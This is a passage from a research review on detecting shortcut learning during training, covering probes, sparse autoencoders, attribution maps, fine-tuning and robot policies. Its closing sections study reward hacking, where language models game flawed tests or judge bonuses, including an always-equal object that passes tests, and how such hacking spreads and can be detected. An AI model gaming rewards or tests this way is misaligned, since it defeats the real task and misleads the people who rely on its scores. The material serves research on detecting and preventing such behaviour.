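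Adnan and colleagues take their interpretation from the information bottleneck theory of deep learning, which Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed in 2015. The theory holds that a good representation keeps what is needed to predict the label and discards the rest of the input. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) recounts that the theory predicts a fitting phase, in which the representation gains information about the label, followed by a compression phase, in which it loses information about the input. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in 2017.

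Other researchers did not always find the compression phase. According to the summary in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Andrew Saxe and colleagues saw no compression in networks with ReLU, but Marylou Gabrié and colleagues found that it can occur with ReLU. ReLU is a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero. In *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks* (2018), changing only the starting weights drastically altered the mutual information curves but left the final training and test performance identical. A harmless choice of starting weights could therefore set off an alarm based on the curve's shape.

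Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers estimate mutual information. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, explains that in an ordinary network with continuous inputs, the true value is usually infinite, so the published curves depend on the estimation method. A common method sorts activations into bins. Suppose four images have activations of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and the bins are 0.25 wide. Each image falls into its own bin, which gives an estimate of 2 bits. If the network halves every activation, the images share two bins and the estimate drops to 1 bit. No information is lost, because doubling the activations would restore them. Geiger concludes that apparent compression often reflects activations shrinking or clustering, and that the evidence against a causal link between compression and good generalisation is stronger than the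 evidence for one.

Adnan and colleagues avoid the problem of infinite values because the outputs of their collection of networks vary randomly, which makes the mutual information finite. They acknowledge the wider debate. It is still uncertain whether a fall in mutual information means that the network has found a shortcut.

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, studied compression in networks whose activations are all 0 or 1, where the true mutual information is also finite. Even then, 10,000 test images were enough for reliable estimates only in layers of up to about ten neurons. Compression was common across the 375 networks. In a large majority of the experiments with weight decay, the mutual information estimate ended at least 25% below its peak. But compression was not consistently associated with better or worse accuracy on held-out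 data.

One of their networks, trained on ordinary MNIST digits, compressed strongly within the first 100 of 3,000 epochs. Its final mutual information was slightly above log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, which suggests that the representation had mostly collapsed to ten patterns, one for each digit. A shortcut alarm triggered by strong compression would have flagged this network, although the researchers had added no spurious feature to the images.

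Low mutual information can also be a good sign. *Bounding generalization error with input compression* (2022) uses the same kind of infinite-width estimate to calculate an upper bound on how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data, and lower mutual information gives a tighter bound. This is compatible with treating low mutual information as a warning, because such bounds assume that the new data come from the same source as the training data. A network that recognises even digits by their patch generalises well to new digits with the same patches. Low mutual information can therefore accompany high matched accuracy whether the network has discarded the background or the bird.

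## Probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution maps on checkpoints

Researchers use prediction depth and mutual information to look for signs that a task has become too easy. Most interpretability tools have the broader purpose of finding out what information a network holds or which parts of an input affected its answer. Researchers usually apply these tools to finished networks, but they can also run them on every checkpoint. For early detection, a tool's reading has to change when the network starts relying on a cue and stay roughly constant otherwise.

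### What a probe can read

A linear probe multiplies each activation in a layer by a weight and adds up the results. To predict one of ten colours, it computes ten such sums and picks the colour with the largest sum. Researchers train only the probe's weights and leave the network unchanged. The probe's accuracy on new images measures the colour's decodability. To follow a cue through training, researchers fit a new probe at each checkpoint.

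In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe's accuracy depends on how useful the cue is. They gave each FashionMNIST picture one of ten colours and trained convolutional networks to classify the garment. The correlation between colour and garment ranged from zero to perfect, with five networks at each level. The probe could decode colour from the activations even when the colours were random and so irrelevant to the task. An alarm based on this probe would have been false in that case, as with Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks.

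Walker and colleagues propose probing *centroids* instead of activations. The centroid of part of a network lists, for each input to that part, how fast the sum of the outputs rises as that input increases. If the outputs add up to 3*h*₁ + 0*h*₂, the centroid is (3, 0), with a zero for the unused input *h*₂. A network with ReLU activations consists of linear pieces, so its centroid changes only when the input moves to a different piece. Probing centroids therefore tests whether the network processes red images differently from blue ones. In the experiment, probes could read colour from centroids only to the extent that colour was linked to the garment. Extracting centroids took 10% to 15% longer than extracting activations.

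This is closer to measuring reliance, but it can still miss reliance that exists or suggest reliance that doesn't. If part of a network computes 3*h*₁ + 2*h*₂, where *h*₂ carries the colour, its centroid is (3, 2) for every image. No probe could read the colour from that centroid, although the output depends on colour. Now suppose colour matches the garment in 90% of images and a network recognises garments purely by shape. A probe that can read the garment from the centroids can then guess the colour correctly 90% of the time. This could explain some of the rise in the experiment, unless the probe's images paired colours and garments at random. Anyone monitoring centroids should use such images.

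### Probes that reach their ceiling at once

Probe accuracy can also rise too early to track later changes. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) followed elements of Python, such as the *for* loop, through the training of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. The probes were trained to distinguish a word in its programming role from the same word elsewhere, for example in a comment. Across 164 elements, median accuracy was 65.3% in the untrained model and 99.8% at the first trained checkpoint. That checkpoint came after 1,000 steps, about 0.2% of the main training run, so accuracy had almost no room to rise during the rest of the run. Checkpoints within those 1,000 steps might have shown a gradual rise.

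Wilam instead measures how strongly each neuron responds to the element's role. A generator writes one set of prompts with the word in its role and a matching set with the word in other roles. In simplified form, each neuron's entry in the profile is

(average activation in the role − average activation in other roles) / the neuron's usual spread

An entry of 2 means the role raises the neuron's activation by twice its usual spread. Wilam draws the prompts twice and uses the distance between the two profiles as a unit of noise. The median profile moved by 8.56 noise units between the first two trained checkpoints, and still moved by 3.56 units per 1,000 steps around step 20,000. The profile therefore kept changing long after the probes had reached their ceiling.

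To test whether the neurons mattered, Wilam set the activations of the 5% with the largest entries to zero. The table shows how much more this raised the model's loss than zeroing random sets of the same size did, at places where Python's grammar determines the next word. Tokens are the pieces of text a language model processes, and the loss is in nats, units based on the natural logarithm.

| Training tokens | Median probe accuracy | Median extra loss from removing the neurons |
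|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion | 99.8% | 0.06 nats |
| 83.9 billion | 99.9% | 0.25 nats |
| 2,034 billion | 99.9% | 0.40 nats |

The neurons' effect on predictions grew more than sixfold while probe accuracy barely changed. The removal test covered only 16 elements, and its last figure has a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.70, so the exact growth is uncertain.

Wilam did not look for shortcuts, but the method could be adapted by comparing activations for the same birds on water and on land. Someone would have to name the cue first, and showing that the network relies on it would still require removing the neurons. Even the trend in a profile can mislead. During training, the raw response fell for 148 of 169 elements, but the overall response measured in units of the neurons' usual spread rose for 144, because that spread was shrinking. An alarm based on the scaled figure could therefore go off while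 the raw response was weakening.

### Sparse autoencoders and the life of a feature

A sparse autoencoder can suggest cues that nobody has named. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations *h* from a long list of fixed patterns:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a direction in activation space, and each *f* is the strength of that direction for the current input. Training makes the sum accurate while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero for any one input. Researchers then try to work out what the inputs that give a feature a high strength have in common. One feature might respond to chest drains and another to text at the edge of an X-ray.

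Autoencoders are hard to use on successive checkpoints because each autoencoder learns its own list of features. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) handled this by matching features across checkpoints. They trained a separate autoencoder for each of four layers at seven checkpoints of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They then ran the same 20,000 text positions through neighbouring checkpoints and paired features whose activation strengths had a correlation of at least 0.5.

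About 50 features in each model were stable across at least four of the six trained checkpoints. In the smaller model, 37 of these 51 features already existed at step 1,000 of 143,000. To test whether the stable features mattered, Stecher and colleagues removed all of them at once from all four layers. This raised the loss by 0.90 nats, compared with 0.57 for a similar number of equally broad but less persistent features and about zero for narrow ones. The intervals for the first two figures overlap, but the difference was clearer in the larger model, where the corresponding increases were 0.52 and 0.14.

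Removing features one at a time showed no difference between broad and narrow features, so a monitor that tests single features could miss a group that matters jointly. Nearly all the increase in loss from removing features together came from 19 that were hard to interpret, many of which responded to things like broken characters. Jointly removing the 32 features with clearer meanings raised this model's loss by only 0.001 nats, yet a person browsing for suspicious features would naturally concentrate on these.

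Stecher and colleagues also tried to predict at step 1,000 which features would persist. Their predictor ranked a feature that would persist above one that would not about 80% of the time in the smaller model and 83% in the larger one. But persistent features are rare, and only 4 of the predictor's top 37 candidates in the smaller model were correct. That is about nine times better than chance, but most alarms with that precision would be false. Persistence also isn't a sign of a shortcut, since a useful core feature should persist too.

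### Autoencoders and known shortcuts

Stecher and colleagues did not target a known shortcut, and no study seems to have followed one through training with a sparse autoencoder. The closest work, *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), uses an autoencoder at every checkpoint, but to detect emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow data makes a language model behave badly more generally. It trains the autoencoder once, on the original model, and keeps it frozen during fine-tuning. This avoids having to match features across checkpoints, but the frozen autoencoder may miss features that fine-tuning creates.

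*Aligned Training* (2026) uses a benchmark in which a classifier predicts a person's profession from autoencoder features, with gender as a known spurious feature correlated with profession. Removing the gender features tests how cleanly the autoencoder has separated gender from profession. This test compares autoencoders but does not show when a network began to use gender.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant test for medical images in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They used 1,152 chest X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. A frozen, pretrained network turned each X-ray into activations, and a linear classifier learned the diagnosis from them. Fel and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the activations and kept the 120 features that best separated the two diagnoses. A language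 model then scored how likely each feature was to be spurious. It identified drains, electrode leads, text markers and image borders without any labels for drains.

The researchers penalised the classifier for depending on the suspicious features. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, while several versions with the penalty matched or exceeded the 56.0% of a classifier trained on balanced data. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 points. The cue was also partly known in advance, because even the more general instructions told the language model to look for medical equipment.

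This method could warn of a shortcut before the classifier is trained, since the frozen network already contains the drain features. But because the network is frozen, those features would be the same whether or not the classifier went on to use them, so they only show which cues are available.

### Maps that follow the brightest pixels

An attribution map scores each pixel by how much it contributed to a prediction. The simplest methods use the gradient of the class score, which is how much the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Others, such as Integrated Gradients, average the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiply that average by the pixel's value.

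Attribution maps owe part of their reputation to a 2019 study in which Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used one to show that a network that seemed to recognise horses was relying on a photographer's watermark. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether such maps reveal what a network has learned. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using images with a translucent watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, on half of each, or on none.

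The first group of networks learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.923 on test images with the same link between watermark and animal as in training, but 0.790 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Networks trained with the watermark on half the images of each animal had AUCs of 0.887 and 0.886 on the same two test sets.

Clark and colleagues then divided the average credit per pixel in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. The ratio was around 2 when a test image had a watermark and around 1 when it did not, for all five attribution methods and all three kinds of training. In the two groups trained with watermarks, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 61% to 70% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the watermark had predicted the animal during training explained only 2% to 3%. The maps therefore looked much the same for networks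 that relied on the shortcut and networks that did not.

The ratio was highest for networks that had never seen a watermark. This may not be entirely an error, because the watermark did affect those networks. Their AUC fell from 0.898 on clean images to 0.871 when half the images had one, and a pixel can affect the score without being a shortcut. But some methods also respond to how the image is stored. Reversing the brightness scale, so that bright pixels had low values, made two of the methods give watermarked areas less credit instead of more. This can easily happen when a method multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. With a gradient of 0.1, a pixel stored as 0.9 gets 0.09 of credit, but the same pixel stored as 0.1 gets 0.01.

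Earlier hospital-tag experiments by Adebayo and colleagues support the same conclusion. They compared attribution maps for tagged hand X-rays between networks that used the tag and networks that ignored it. The maps' similarity ranged from 0.51 to 0.68, depending on the method, where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. Guided Backpropagation was best at highlighting the tag in networks that used it, but its maps also differed least between the two kinds of network. When the planted cue was a blurred background, the attribution methods did poorly at revealing it, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

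Some attribution maps change with a network's reliance on a shortcut. In Fel and colleagues' examples, Grad-CAM highlighted the background for a network trained normally on Waterbirds and the bird for one trained not to rely on the background. These were selected images, though, and Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM.

An attribution map could highlight a watermark at every checkpoint even if the network never used it to tell the classes apart. Comparing average maps with those of a control network at the same training step would be safer, since linking the watermark to the label changed the maps slightly but consistently. Clark and colleagues tested only finished networks, so it is unknown whether that difference appears when the network starts to rely on the watermark or only later.

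### Why the early layers are not enough

Fitting a tool to every layer takes a lot of compute, so it would help if a few early layers were enough. They might be if early layers learn easy features, as prediction depth assumes. Experiments by Tsoy and Konstantinov provide a way to check this. They used networks with six blocks, training some blocks on clean data and others on data in which 127 of every 128 images contained a shortcut.

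If the shortcut depended mainly on how the first half of a network encodes the cue, training that half on clean data should prevent most of the extra errors the shortcut causes. The table adds up their block-by-block results to show what share of those errors this training removed.

| Network | CIFAR-10 with a digit as watermark | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 81% | 51% | 16% |
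| ResNet-18 | 39% | 37% | 7% |
| VGG-11 | 19% | 33% | 13% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 30% | 25% | 5% |

Watching only the first half could make sense for DeiT-Ti with a watermark, but for CelebA it would miss most of the encoding in every network. This difference is plausible because a watermark is a simple local shape, while recognising gender requires combining many parts of a face.

When Tsoy and Konstantinov trained only the final layer on clean data, 67% to 88% of the extra errors disappeared. The earlier layers had evidently kept much of the core feature, but the final layer was giving it too little weight, which no probe on the early layers could detect. These networks were all pretrained on ImageNet and measured at the end of fine-tuning, so how much each layer contributes to the errors could differ at early checkpoints.

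### From presence to use

To find out whether a network uses a cue, researchers can change the cue inside the network and see whether the output changes. Let *z* be the activations at one layer, *v* a direction of length 1 along which they change with the cue, and *s*(*z*) the score that the remaining layers compute. The coordinate *z · v* then says how much of the cue is present. Fel and colleagues use several measures of dependence as training penalties, and the same measures could serve as readings at a checkpoint:

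- **Gradient:** how fast *s* changes when the activations move slightly along *v*.
- **Deletion:** how much *s* changes when the coordinate is set to zero.
- **Swap:** how much *s* changes when the coordinate is replaced with the one from another image.

If the coordinate is 2 for water and −1 for land, and the score rises by 0.5 for each unit, then changing the coordinate from 2 to −1 lowers the score by 1.5. If the later layers don't use the coordinate, the score stays the same.

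When the score is a weighted sum and the coordinate varies across images, all three measures are zero across those images only if the score doesn't depend on *v*. In other networks, the measures can disagree. For example, if the score rises until the coordinate reaches 1 and then levels off, the gradient at 2 is zero, but swapping the 2 for −1 lowers the score. Swapping also uses values that occur in real images, whereas zero may be a value that doesn't normally occur in the network.

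The result depends heavily on finding the right direction, and a probe often finds the wrong one. Suppose one activation equals the cue plus noise, and a second equals the noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise. If the score depends only on the second activation, the network ignores the cue, but moving the activations along the probe's direction still changes the score and causes a false alarm. The difference between the average activations with and without the cue avoids this error because it points along the first activation only.

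On Waterbirds with a frozen network, Fel and colleagues got about 90% worst-group accuracy by penalising dependence along the difference of averages, compared with about 80% along a probe's direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows more generally that a probe can decode a quantity well while its direction fails under intervention. It recommends choosing the strength of regularisation, which keeps the probe's weights small, by how well the direction works in interventions rather than by the probe's accuracy.

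Autoencoder features need the same kind of test. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a feature can have the right direction but never activate when the cue is present, so removing it does nothing. The paper measures how specific a removal is by dividing the change in the intended feature by the average change in the others. A ratio of 10 suggests a targeted effect, while a ratio near 1 suggests general damage.

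In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features that matter to a probe with those that matter to a language model's true-or-false answers. Removing 16 features that ranked highly for both changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. When they ranked the features on one half of the data and tested the removals on the other half, the first two figures were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%. Random removals are an essential control because damaging any part of a network can change its output.

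The absence of an effect is harder to interpret. The features Stecher and colleagues studied mattered as a group but had no visible effect individually, and a network can also keep a cue in a form that a linear direction misses. When Fel and colleagues used LEACE to remove the linear trace of the background from one layer during training, a new linear probe there had an AUC of only 0.59. But a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers. Someone monitoring only the linear direction at that layer could have concluded that the network had lost the background information.

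### The cost at each checkpoint

Interventions need no retraining, but they can require many predictions. In a hypothetical study with 120 candidate features, 1,000 test images and 100 checkpoints, removing each feature separately would require 12 million passes through the layers above it. Training on an image takes roughly three times as much compute as a prediction, so these passes would use at most as much compute as training on 4 million images, or about three epochs of ImageNet. Gradients can estimate the effects of all 120 features at once, using about as much compute as 300,000 predictions. Researchers could use these estimates to select a few features, then test them by removal, along with some random features and some groups of features.

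The autoencoders and stored activations add to this. Stecher and colleagues needed 28 autoencoders for each model, and covering 100 checkpoints at the same four layers would require 400. Wilam's full record of 61 versions of one model takes up about 2,000 gigabytes.

For a known cue, changing the image often takes less work than changing activations. Testing each of 1,000 birds on both backgrounds takes 2,000 predictions per checkpoint and captures the cue's effect through every layer. Fel and colleagues used 64 birds on both backgrounds to find the background's direction, so they could have measured reliance directly from pairs like these. Changing activations is more useful when the image is hard to edit convincingly, as with a drain that crosses a lung, or when researchers have found a possible cue with an autoencoder and nobody has made test images for it.

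## Language models, robot policies and reinforcement learning

Most of the image classifiers discussed so far learned one task from labelled pictures. A language model starts fine-tuning with a great deal of knowledge from pretraining, so its activations may already contain both the shortcut and the core feature at step 0. In reinforcement learning, the network produces its own training data and a reward replaces the labels. An early-warning measure that works on Waterbirds may therefore fail in either setting.

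### Word overlap during fine-tuning

One of the best-studied shortcuts in language comes from the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, which the earlier experiment on tense also used. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for this task, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually follows from it, so a model can do well by counting shared words. This shortcut fails on "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) introduced HANS, a test set that includes many such conflict examples.

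Adding similar examples to the training data reduced the problem but could create a new shortcut. In one test, the added examples with a passive first sentence included only cases where the second sentence did not follow from the first. BERT, a pretrained language model, then got 0% right on passive cases where the second sentence did follow, probably because it had learned to associate a passive first sentence with "does not follow".

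Like image models, language models with similar accuracy on held-out data can generalize differently. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, changing only the classifier's random starting weights and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored close to 84% on MNLI's held-out data but differed widely on the word-overlap tests.

*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) tracked reliance on word overlap across epochs. In five sizes of BERT, this reliance started fairly high and gradually fell, and larger models generally relied on overlap less. A warning early in training would have been correct at the time but would have overstated how much the finished model relied on overlap.

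A few models did not seem to follow this pattern. ELECTRA-large, for example, already scored 89.2% on held-out data halfway through its first epoch, and its reliance score fell by 3.7 points from then until the end of training. The paper suggests that such models may start using the heuristic very early and then stop. If so, one checkpoint per epoch is too few to detect the shortcut phase in a pretrained model.

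### When a cue lines up with the task

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes a measure for exactly this kind of fine-tuning. At every tenth of the run, Singh fits two linear probes to each layer, one for the task label and one for the cue. Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space. The measure is the absolute cosine of the angle between the two directions:

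entanglement = |*w*(task) · *w*(cue)| / (length of *w*(task) × length of *w*(cue))

It is 0 if the directions are at right angles and 1 if they lie along the same line. The idea is that a model can represent a cue harmlessly as long as the cue's direction stays separate from the task's.

Singh fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Two of the three cues were added artificially to SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. In one version, negative sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In the other, positive sentences began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". The third cue was the natural word overlap in MNLI. The table shows results at a 99% agreement rate. The gap is accuracy on test data where the cue always agrees with the label, minus accuracy on data where the cue doesn't help predict the label.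 The entanglement ranges are approximate and were read from the training curves for the deeper layers.

| Cue | Llama: entanglement | Llama: gap | Gemma: entanglement | Gemma: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 0.25–0.28 | 51 points | 0.31–0.34 | 39 points |
| Speaker label | 0.09–0.15 | 30 points | 0.08–0.14 | 15 points |
| Word overlap | 0.10–0.15 | 15 points | 0.06–0.11 | 14 points |

Capitals had both the highest entanglement and the largest gap, as the idea predicts. Singh treats word overlap as a case of harmful entanglement and the speaker label as a negative control, a cue that the model carries without much harm. But the two cues' entanglement ranges overlap, and on Llama the gap for the speaker label was twice the gap for word overlap.

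Singh writes that entanglement sometimes rises before accuracy suffers. The published curves can't confirm this because they show entanglement during training but accuracy only at the end. With 2,000 training sentences, three epochs and an effective batch size of 64, an SST-2 run lasts about 94 steps, and the first reading comes at about step 9. Entanglement for capitals was already high by then and changed little afterwards. Some of this entanglement may have come from the pretrained model, which would make it a poor sign of what the model learned during fine-tuning.

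The same experiments show a limit of methods that rely on early errors. When Singh applied JTT to Llama with the capitals cue, the first round of training produced only 7 errors in 10,000 examples, which left almost no examples for JTT to upweight.

### Forecasting the winner before training

In a 2026 experiment, researchers tried to predict, before training, which of two cues a text classifier would learn. They chose 37 features that a passage can have or lack, such as being in Spanish, containing code or stating something false. They trained classifiers on pairs of features that always went together, for example Spanish code against English prose. They then used the two-by-two design to test the classifiers on the missing combinations, Spanish prose and English code. There were 663 usable pairs, each matched up in two ways, which gave 1,326 contests, all on the language model Qwen3-1.7B.

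One number per feature, its strength, was enough to predict most results:

average log-odds in favour of feature A over feature B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

As with chess ratings, the difference between two features' strengths predicts which one the classifier will follow. If Spanish had a strength of 8 and code a strength of 3, the predicted log-odds would be 5, so the classifier would follow Spanish with about 99% probability. To test the strengths, the experimenters left out one pair at a time, recalculated the strengths from the rest and predicted the missing result. They predicted the winner correctly in 92.4% of pairs for fine-tuned models and 96.5% for linear probes.

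Lying and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) were among the weakest features, so a classifier meant to catch lies could easily learn tone instead if the lies in its training data were less emotional. In one such case, a fine-tuned model confidently misclassified a passage of absurd falsehoods about ocean tides because the passage had a flat tone.

These scores predict a shortcut but don't detect one during training, because they come from classifiers that have already been trained. A feature outside the original 37 would need its own contests before it could be scored. The training data also had no conflict examples, unlike most of the datasets in earlier sections. When the experimenters added some, the result depended on how many there were rather than on their share of the data. The share is central to the theory of networks trained from scratch, so that part of the theory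 may not apply to pretrained models.

A single score also doesn't explain some results. A model fine-tuned to distinguish confident, happy passages from hesitant, sad ones learned mood, but one fine-tuned with the moods swapped learned confidence. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every input the same label.

The lead experimenter also acknowledged that AI agents did most of the coding and that nobody reviewed the code in detail. Language models wrote most of the passages, and people checked only a sample of them. The experimenter gave the overall account about an 80% chance of being right, but thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong.

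### Robots that follow the view instead of the instruction

A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained such models on two simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to pick up a bowl. Each task had its own camera angle, so a model could tell the tasks apart by the view and ignore the instruction. The test paired the instruction for one task with the camera angle of the other.

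The shortcut rate is the share of all crossed trials in which the robot attempts the task that matches the view. In this setup, a trial counted toward this rate if the gripper was closer to the wrong bowl when it first closed. With the largest difference in camera angle, the model π0 succeeded in 0% of crossed trials and had a shortcut rate of 99%. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, succeeded in 10%, but its shortcut rate was 0%. Conflict accuracy alone would have made the two models look almost equally dependent on the view, because it doesn't separate shortcut trials from other failures.

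Running a robot through many trials at every checkpoint is slow, even in simulation. Gerigk and colleagues therefore also defined the action margin, which needs only the model's activations for the first image of each trial. They take the average activations for each of the two training combinations and check which average a crossed example is closer to:

action margin = (distance to the instructed task − distance to the task that matches the view) / distance between the two averages

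If the distances are 3, 1 and 4, the margin is 0.5. A positive margin means the activations are closer to the wrong task. Across 21 combinations of model and camera angle, the ranking by margin closely matched the ranking by shortcut rate (Kendall's τ = 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). The comparison used finished models, so it is unknown whether the margin rises before the robot starts making mistakes.

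A third measure, language share, did follow the models through training. It compares how far the activations move when only the instruction changes with how far they move when only the view changes:

language share = instruction effect / (instruction effect + view effect)

With effects of 1 and 4, the language share is 0.2. During ordinary training, this share rose too little or fell. SmolVLA, the model with no shortcut trials, started with a comparatively high share, and earlier training on robot movements raised the starting value in both kinds of model tested. Measuring language share before fine-tuning might therefore help predict which models will take the shortcut. But without shortcut rates at the same checkpoints, there is no way to calculate a lead time.

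To reduce the shortcut, the researchers trained a small classifier to identify the task from the image features while training the visual part of the model to make the classifier fail. This lowered π0's shortcut rate from 99% to 0% and raised its success in crossed trials to 48%. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance or below, and so did the accuracy of a separate probe that was trained alongside it but did not influence the model. After training ended, however, new probes could still identify the task. The image features had kept changing during training, and a probe trained on changing features can miss information that is still there.

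### Reward hacking as a shortcut

In reinforcement learning, a network tries answers or actions, and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. The reward is usually only an approximation of what people want. A program might score code by running a few tests, or a second language model might grade an essay. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking as behaviour that raises the approximate reward while damaging or bypassing the real goal. The flaw in the reward corresponds to the spurious feature in shortcut learning, and hacking is reliance on that flaw.

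A classifier sees a fixed share of majority and minority examples, but a network in reinforcement learning changes its own data. If a hack earns a high reward, the next batch will contain more hacks. GRPO, a common training method for language models, can make even a rare hack spread quickly. It generates several answers to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

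Suppose 15 of 16 programs fail the tests and get a reward of 0, and the other passes by cheating and gets 1. The average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the cheating program has an advantage of about 3.9 and each of the others about −0.26. If all 16 programs had passed, honestly or not, every advantage would be zero. Training therefore reinforces cheating most strongly on tasks that the network can't yet solve.

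More answers per prompt also make a rare hack more likely to appear. If 1% of answers are hacks, a group of 16 contains at least one 15% of the time, and a group of 64 does 47% of the time. This fits the finding in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) that hacking took over sooner when each prompt had more answers.

### When hacking takes over

Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs in which language models of two sizes solved programming problems with exploitable tests. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half the answers were hacks. The hack rate before training did not determine the onset, and some models that hacked more at the start took much longer to reach it. The onset also differed between repeated runs with the same settings.

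For each prompt, their simulator tracks the chances of a correct answer, a hack or something else, and learns from past runs how these chances change. After learning from ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the median onset for eight unseen training setups of the larger one with an average error of 11.3%. Predictions based on five real runs of each setup, tested against five others, had an error of 23.5%. The researchers also used the simulator to choose and order the prompts, which delayed the onset by 96.6% in real runs. Like feature strength, the simulator provides a forecast, and it covers only hacks that a detector can already recognise, on prompts from the same pool as the earlier runs.

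Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the flaw themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B with a language model as the judge and added a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as particular words or praise for its own answer. Since they also kept the score without the bonus, they could see when the two came apart. They dated the onset to the step at which both the gap between the scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature passed set thresholds. Six of eight runs reached this point:

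| Training task | Feature with a bonus | Onset (step) | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Following instructions | Set format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

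The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with good answers before hacking began. If 20% of good answers and 10% of poor ones contain the feature, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25. In both tasks, hacking began earlier when the ratio was higher. Rewarding good answers also rewards the features associated with them, much as training a classifier reinforces its use of a background that correlates with the label.

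This is one of the few cases in which a measurement from early in training is correlated with later behavior. But with only three runs per task, both orderings would be perfect by chance about 3% of the time, and the comparison excludes the two runs that never reached an onset. Calculating the ratio also requires knowing the feature and a reliable way to score the answers.

The onset depends on the thresholds and ranges from step 301 to step 443 for the run with a set format.

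Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an AI agent that looks for the onset of hacking in training logs, without access to the planted bonus or the clean score. Its best version found all six onsets and was off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that judged each step separately missed three of the six. The agent did better because it compared early answers with late ones, so in these tests it dated the hacking afterwards rather than warning of it.

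### Signs before frequent hacking

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for a warning sign of reward hacking that appears before the hacking becomes common. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems whose tests had three known flaws. One flaw let a program pass by returning an object that compares as equal to everything. At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same set of programs and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether it would pass the tests, and how to get past the tests. Two other language models graded the replies. The researchers also looked for the same three abilities in the model's activations.

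| Event | Step, from the replies | Step, from the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Model can judge whether a program is correct | 27 | 22 |
| Model can predict whether the tests accept it | 47 | 43 |
| Model can explain how to exploit the tests | 103 | 96 |
| Combined score passes 0.35 | 124 | – |
| At least 25% of the model's own answers are hacks | 164 | – |

The combined score is the share of known hacks for which the model shows all three abilities. It passed its threshold 40 steps before hacking became frequent. However, in an example that Beigi and colleagues give, the model was already using the equality trick at step 40, before hacking became frequent. A lower threshold for the hack rate would have shortened or removed this lead, as in the texture example with control networks. The activation readings could not have served as a live warning, because the researchers found the directions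 for them at step 200, after hacking had become frequent.

Their comparison of checkpoints with similar hack rates is better evidence. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of answers were hacks, the hack rate 20 steps later was 5% if the combined score was low, 18% if it was in the middle and 37% if it was high. The score therefore helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hack rate showed. It may not do so for an unknown flaw, since the questions used hacks that the researchers had already identified.

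A high score means that the model knows how to cheat, even if it rarely does. At about step 180, the researchers switched one copy of the model to a reward based on the complete tests. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the score stayed at about 0.73. The score would have been a false alarm about current behaviour, but it was informative about risk. When the researchers restored the flawed tests 80 steps later, frequent hacking came back within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

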